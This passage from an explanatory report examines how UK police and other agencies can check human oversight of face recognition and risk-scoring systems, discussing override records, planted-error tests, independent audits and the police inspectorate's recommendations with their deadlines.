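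The number of interventions is especially useful for judging oversight. If Western Australia's officers had approached two of the eight people the system wrongly flagged, they would have caught the other six errors before anyone noticed. If they had approached all eight, they would have caught none. The number of false alerts is the same in both cases, so it alone can't show whether the officers' check does any good.

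A low error rate can also hide differences between groups. Essex Police recorded one false match in 383,000 scans, which is too few errors to compare groups. The force paused its live face recognition after it identified "potential accuracy and bias risks", according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Examining a system can therefore lead a force to pause it even when its overall error rate is low.

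That does not always happen. The police chiefs, for example, returned to a lower threshold for the Police National Database. If they had been required to publish the threshold, they would have had to defend it, though they would not have been forced to choose a better one.

### Records of searches and overrides

A record lets someone reconstruct a decision after a complaint. For a face search, Eurasia Review lists the original picture, the candidate matches (where the law allows police to keep them), the reviewing officer's judgement and every later step that relied on it. Big Brother Watch warns that when British police forces fail to record their searches, people can become suspects without a documented reason.

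Many agencies could also record how often reviewers override a system, but the figure is easy to misread. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that estimates the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases, which the EDPS says raises questions about whether their judgement was independent.

Two reviewers can each agree with a system 95 per cent of the time and still differ greatly in how well they correct its errors. Suppose the system is wrong in 5 of 100 cases. A reviewer who overrides exactly those five leaves no errors. A reviewer who overrides five cases at random leaves 9.5 on average, because most of those overrides reverse correct decisions. To tell the two apart, the agency has to record what later turned out to be true in the cases they overrode and in a sample of those they did not.

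Green notes that some official guidance, including the ICO's, treats decisions as automated in effect if reviewers agree with the system very often. If a regulator applied this mechanically, it would encourage the reviewers of an accurate system to override correct results. Reviewers are instead pushed to follow the system when only overrides require a written reason or a supervisor's approval, as in Allegheny County. An agency could reduce that pressure by asking reviewers to explain a random sample of their decisions, whether or not they followed the system.

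### Planting known errors

Airports test baggage screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images they see. The EDPS recommends this technique, called threat image projection, as a model for other reviewers. The pictures appear at unpredictable times, and the screener learns immediately whether she missed one. An agency can use the technique to measure how many errors its reviewers catch without waiting for a real disaster. Regular practice may also keep reviewers alert, as short bursts of frequent targets did in Wolfe's experiments.

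The test is harder to build for a probability score. A screener who misses a planted gun has made a mistake, but a person's later reoffending doesn't show that a reviewer was wrong to accept a 30 per cent risk estimate. An agency could instead plant scores calculated from wrong data, such as another person's income, similar to the wrong scores that the technical fault in Allegheny County produced. For decisions based on recorded facts, the agency could reuse old claims in which payslips later proved the system wrong.

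Measuring accurately how often a reviewer catches planted errors takes many cases. If she catches 14 of 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval for her true catch rate runs from 46 to 88 per cent, so she might be missing more than half of them. If she catches 70 of 100, the interval narrows to 60 to 79 per cent. The agency must also count how many correct results she rejects, because a reviewer who rejected every result would catch every planted error.

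Even a large test may overstate how well reviewers catch errors. People find more targets when targets are common, so an agency that plants errors in one file in ten will probably measure a higher detection rate than reviewers achieve when one file in a hundred is wrong. Obvious fakes would raise the measured rate further. The EDPS gives no figures on how much planted errors improve decisions outside baggage screening, so an agency that tries them should compare the tested reviewers with untested colleagues.

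### Independent audits

Agencies have little reason to look for evidence that their own oversight fails. Brian Plastow, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, says police in England and Wales are "really just marking their own homework" when they make claims about accuracy, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. An external auditor can compare records from several agencies and ask for evidence that nobody has collected. The EDPS thinks auditors should examine the reviewers as well as the software, including how much the reviewers depend on the software's output and whether they see it before forming their own view.

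The ICO has audited five British police forces with their consent. Its report, *Facial recognition in policing*, describes good practice in places but a need for significant improvements. According to Biometric Update, the ICO made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted 93 fully and 14 partly. The ICO rated Greater Manchester's controls on searches of recorded images as "limited", because the force had no policy for using the Police National Database and had not defined who was responsible for what.

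The auditors read policies and records, interviewed staff and watched demonstrations of the technology. These methods are good for finding a missing policy, but they don't measure how often an officer accepts the wrong face. Accepting an auditor's recommendation also doesn't show that the error rate will fall. The public would learn more about oversight if an audit included a test with known errors or traced a random sample of searches to their outcomes.

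British police must already audit 1 per cent of their own face searches. According to National Police Chiefs' Council figures reported by LBC, two forces audited the required number and ten audited more. Two others had auditors who could not access the database, and the 29 forces mentioned earlier had no auditor or sent in no complete return. So it seems that only 12 of the 43 territorial forces in England and Wales could show that they had met the requirement.

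Auditing a flat 1 per cent of searches is also a poor rule for small forces. Suppose officers mishandle one search in a hundred. A force that makes 25,000 searches a year must audit 250, which gives it about a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one mishandled search. A force that makes 1,000 must audit only ten, and its chance is about 10 per cent. Requiring a minimum number of audits would give the smaller force's managers a better idea of whether they have a problem.

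### The police inspectorate's recommendations

The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, has proposed several of these safeguards together. After the Home Secretary asked it to review face searches of recorded images, inspectors visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026. They made 16 recommendations, and Biometric Update reports deadlines for the main ones.

| Safeguard | What should happen | Deadline |
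|---|---|---|
| Corroboration | The national policing college reviews training and adds guidance on face searches to courses for investigators | 30 June 2027 |
| Local rules | Every force has a policy on face searches | Mid-2027 |
| Publication | The National Police Chiefs' Council sets rules for communicating with the public | 30 June 2027 |
| Internal audit | Officials review the audit requirements | 30 June 2027 |
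| Law | The Home Office considers legislation and introduces a requirement for a statutory code of practice | 30 June 2027 |
| Records | The council specifies what data forces must collect, so that they can assess results | End of 2027 |
| Independent oversight | The government creates a framework for all police face recognition | End of 2027 |

The training is meant to correct the weak grasp of corroboration that HMICFRS found among less experienced investigators. But it is a weaker safeguard than Detroit's rule, because a training record doesn't show what evidence an officer had when he made an arrest. The planned code of practice could include a rule like Detroit's. It could also require a supervisor to check the evidence before an arrest.

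The recommendations on records could do more. The inspectors found that forces often lacked the information to judge how much face searches contributed to their investigations. If the council required each force to record what happened after every potential match, it could estimate how many candidates were wrong, how many of the wrong ones officers rejected, and how many led to an arrest. It could also use the data to choose a better threshold. West Yorkshire Police already uses software to manage and analyse its searches, which the inspectorate praised.

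The deadlines leave time for many more searches. British police make more than 300,000 search requests a year. At that rate, they will make roughly 180,000 between the report's publication in November 2026 and the end of June 2027. The inspectorate can't force anyone to meet the deadlines. Amanda Blakeman of the National Police Chiefs' Council told LBC that work had already begun in the areas the recommendations cover. The Home Office has promised legislation on live face recognition, but the inspectorate's report concerns searches of recorded images.

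The timetable could also make it hard to learn which safeguards work. Forces are due to have their policies in place by mid-2027, before the council has to specify the data that would show whether the policies help. The inspectorate wants a new national face recognition system, with compulsory training, by December 2027. If wrongful arrests then become rarer, better software, better training or better policies could explain it. Police could partly separate these effects by starting to record outcomes now and introducing the training in different forces at different times.
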